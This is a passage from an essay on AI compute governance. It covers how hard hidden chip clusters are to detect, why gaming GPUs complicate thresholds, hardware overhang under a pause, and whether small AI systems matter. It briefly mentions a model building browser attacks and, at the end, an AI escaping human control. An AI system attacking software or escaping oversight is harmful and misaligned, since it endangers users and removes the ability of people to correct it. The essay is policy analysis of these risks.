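| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easily, unless the owner works hard to hide it |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably, from its cooling equipment and electricity use |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Much harder, because its cooling looks like a hospital's or a hotel's |
| 100 | 10 months | Very hard, because it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | Probably not reliably |

A group with between 100 and 1,000 hidden H100s could therefore break the ban within a year and might never be found. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is easier to track new chips, because so few companies can make them, and to monitor chips in known locations. Existing chips in unknown locations are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in their comparison. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Koopmanschap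 and Barten's figure of 10,000 for what satellites can find comes from a single study, though, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Gaming hardware makes a low limit harder to enforce. An H100 is only about six times as fast as an RTX 4090, so 16 H100s do about as much arithmetic as 93 of these gaming cards. The practical gap is wider, because gaming cards have less memory and slower links to one another. Still, the difference in speed is too small for a treaty to control every dangerous chip without also covering home computers. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

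### A day on one chip

In a comment on MIRI's post, a reader raised the possibility that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 at full speed would take

10²⁰ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours. At 40% of its peak speed, a single gaming card would need about 17 days. The total is a hundredth of the amount at which MIRI would start monitoring. No treaty could police training on that scale, and the reader concluded that any plan should avoid depending on being able to do so.

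The figure of 10²⁰ FLOP seems very low, at about a three-thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain implies 6 × 10²¹ FLOP over 20 years, so the AI would have to learn far more from each calculation than a person does. Even the small training runs that Byrnes imagines would use about 50 times as much. But this doesn't rule out 10²⁰ FLOP being enough, because evolution may be a poor guide to how efficient a learner can be.

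Even if dangerous AI needed 10²² FLOP, 16 unmonitored H100s could supply it in about 18 days at 40% of their peak speed. A limit on hardware can delay dangerous AI if it needs a data centre, but offers little protection if a small cluster is enough. In that case, governments would have to rely on restricting the research itself or preparing defences.

### What training compute leaves out

A model can also become more dangerous without crossing any training threshold. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that fine-tuning, tools and better instructions can match the improvement from 5 to 30 times more training compute. Letting a model reason for longer can improve its answers further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about whether to count only pretraining compute or also compute used for later training and inference.

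The EU AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training text, as well as for pretraining, so a developer who has a larger model write the text must include that compute. But the Act's examples don't mention the compute used to train the larger model, even though that compute is usually the bigger part of what a distilled model depends on.

Some dangerous models may never need much compute. Pistillo and colleagues describe MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs. When researchers set it to search for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A separate threshold is sensible in principle, but regulators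 would have to establish what a model was trained on, and some specialised models may need too little compute for any threshold to be practical.

Lawmakers could try to keep up with better methods by setting the limit in effective compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would then fall each year as algorithms improve, but estimates of the rate of improvement differ. By 2026, the threshold would be 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, 3.7 × 10²³ at 3-fold and 4.6 × 10²² at 6-fold. Companies would have strong reasons to argue for the lowest rate.

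Restrictions on training also come too late for abilities that already exist. Anyone can download GLM 5.3, for example, and a ban on new training wouldn't stop people from using it to attack browsers. MIRI wrote its agreement assuming that no one had yet trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Scher and colleagues say that once such an AI exists, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive.

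### Would a pause make later progress more sudden?

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because it could add to the hardware overhang. If factories kept making chips during the pause, abilities that would otherwise have appeared over several years could appear within months of its end, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued similarly in 2023 that developing AGI sooner would probably make the transition more gradual because less unused compute would have built up.

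Byrnes replies that the hardware already exists. If one gaming PC could run a human-level AI, as he thinks likely, the overhang is there whether or not developers pause. Continuing with current methods doesn't reduce it either, because successful products give companies money and a reason to buy more chips. Those chips would all be available to whoever finds a better method.

Byrnes's reply is strongest on whether a human-level AI could run at all. It is weaker on what happens next, because ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) tries to estimate how much difference extra chips would make. It examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause software progress in about 2030 while they continue to build data centres. The extra compute could help researchers make AI safer, but if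 the deal collapsed, it would also speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI.

The proposal implies about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and another 100 times by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast. The speed-up is therefore

5² = 25 times by 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times by 2040.

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These times depend heavily on the factor of five. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion in 2040 would be 16 times as fast and take about three weeks.

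Unused algorithms would build up as well. Companies could keep looking for better algorithms as long as they published them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the agreement could start using all the banned ones at once. Forethought worries that this would make the pause unstable, because a government that feared a secret project elsewhere would be tempted to start its own first.

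The proposal aims to deter cheating by placing American data centres where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones where the United States could. Forethought doubts this would work. A few days' delay in detecting a violation could be too long, and a government might be unwilling to destroy the other side's data centres if it expected to lose its own in return. The plan also requires countries to be ready to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

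Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could easily allow more chips later, but would struggle to scrap data centres that had become very valuable. But software is easier to steal than a data centre, and a secret project could use it on hidden chips. Forethought is unsure which plan is safer and still broadly supports the proposal it criticises.

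In principle, MIRI's agreement deals with both kinds of stockpile. It restricts research and allows the United States and China to limit chip production so that nobody can build up a large reserve. But it doesn't remove existing chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that a country could use them to break out of the agreement quickly. If all AI chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, they say, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The overhang argument is therefore a better objection to a pause that lets chip production continue than to one that stops it. If Byrnes is right, though, neither kind of pause would remove the danger, because a small part of the existing stock would be enough to build dangerous AI.

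### Do small systems matter if larger ones outmatch them?

One reason to regulate only the largest training runs is that their developers will usually reach a dangerous ability first. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that responsible developers could use their lead to study the ability and build defences before it spreads. On this view, a small group that reaches the same level a year later will face better-protected targets. Compute thresholds then need to cover only the first model to reach a dangerous ability.

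Scher and colleagues reply, as Byrnes does, that some attacks may be cheap to carry out and almost impossible to defend against, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. They expect that even where defence eventually wins, there will be a period in which AI can attack systems nobody has yet secured.

The evidence from software supports both sides. Open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months on AISI's cybersecurity tests, which gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws. But GLM 5.3 built its browser attacks from fixes that had not yet reached users. Even if a larger model finds a flaw first, people remain exposed until they install the update.

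A lead of a few months helps much less against a pathogen. A larger AI might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of others. Small systems therefore matter for biological attacks even if every large developer is careful.

For an AI that escapes human control, the answer depends on whether people can control the larger systems. If they can, those systems could help find and stop a smaller one that has escaped. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. If it is right, the larger systems would be the greater danger.
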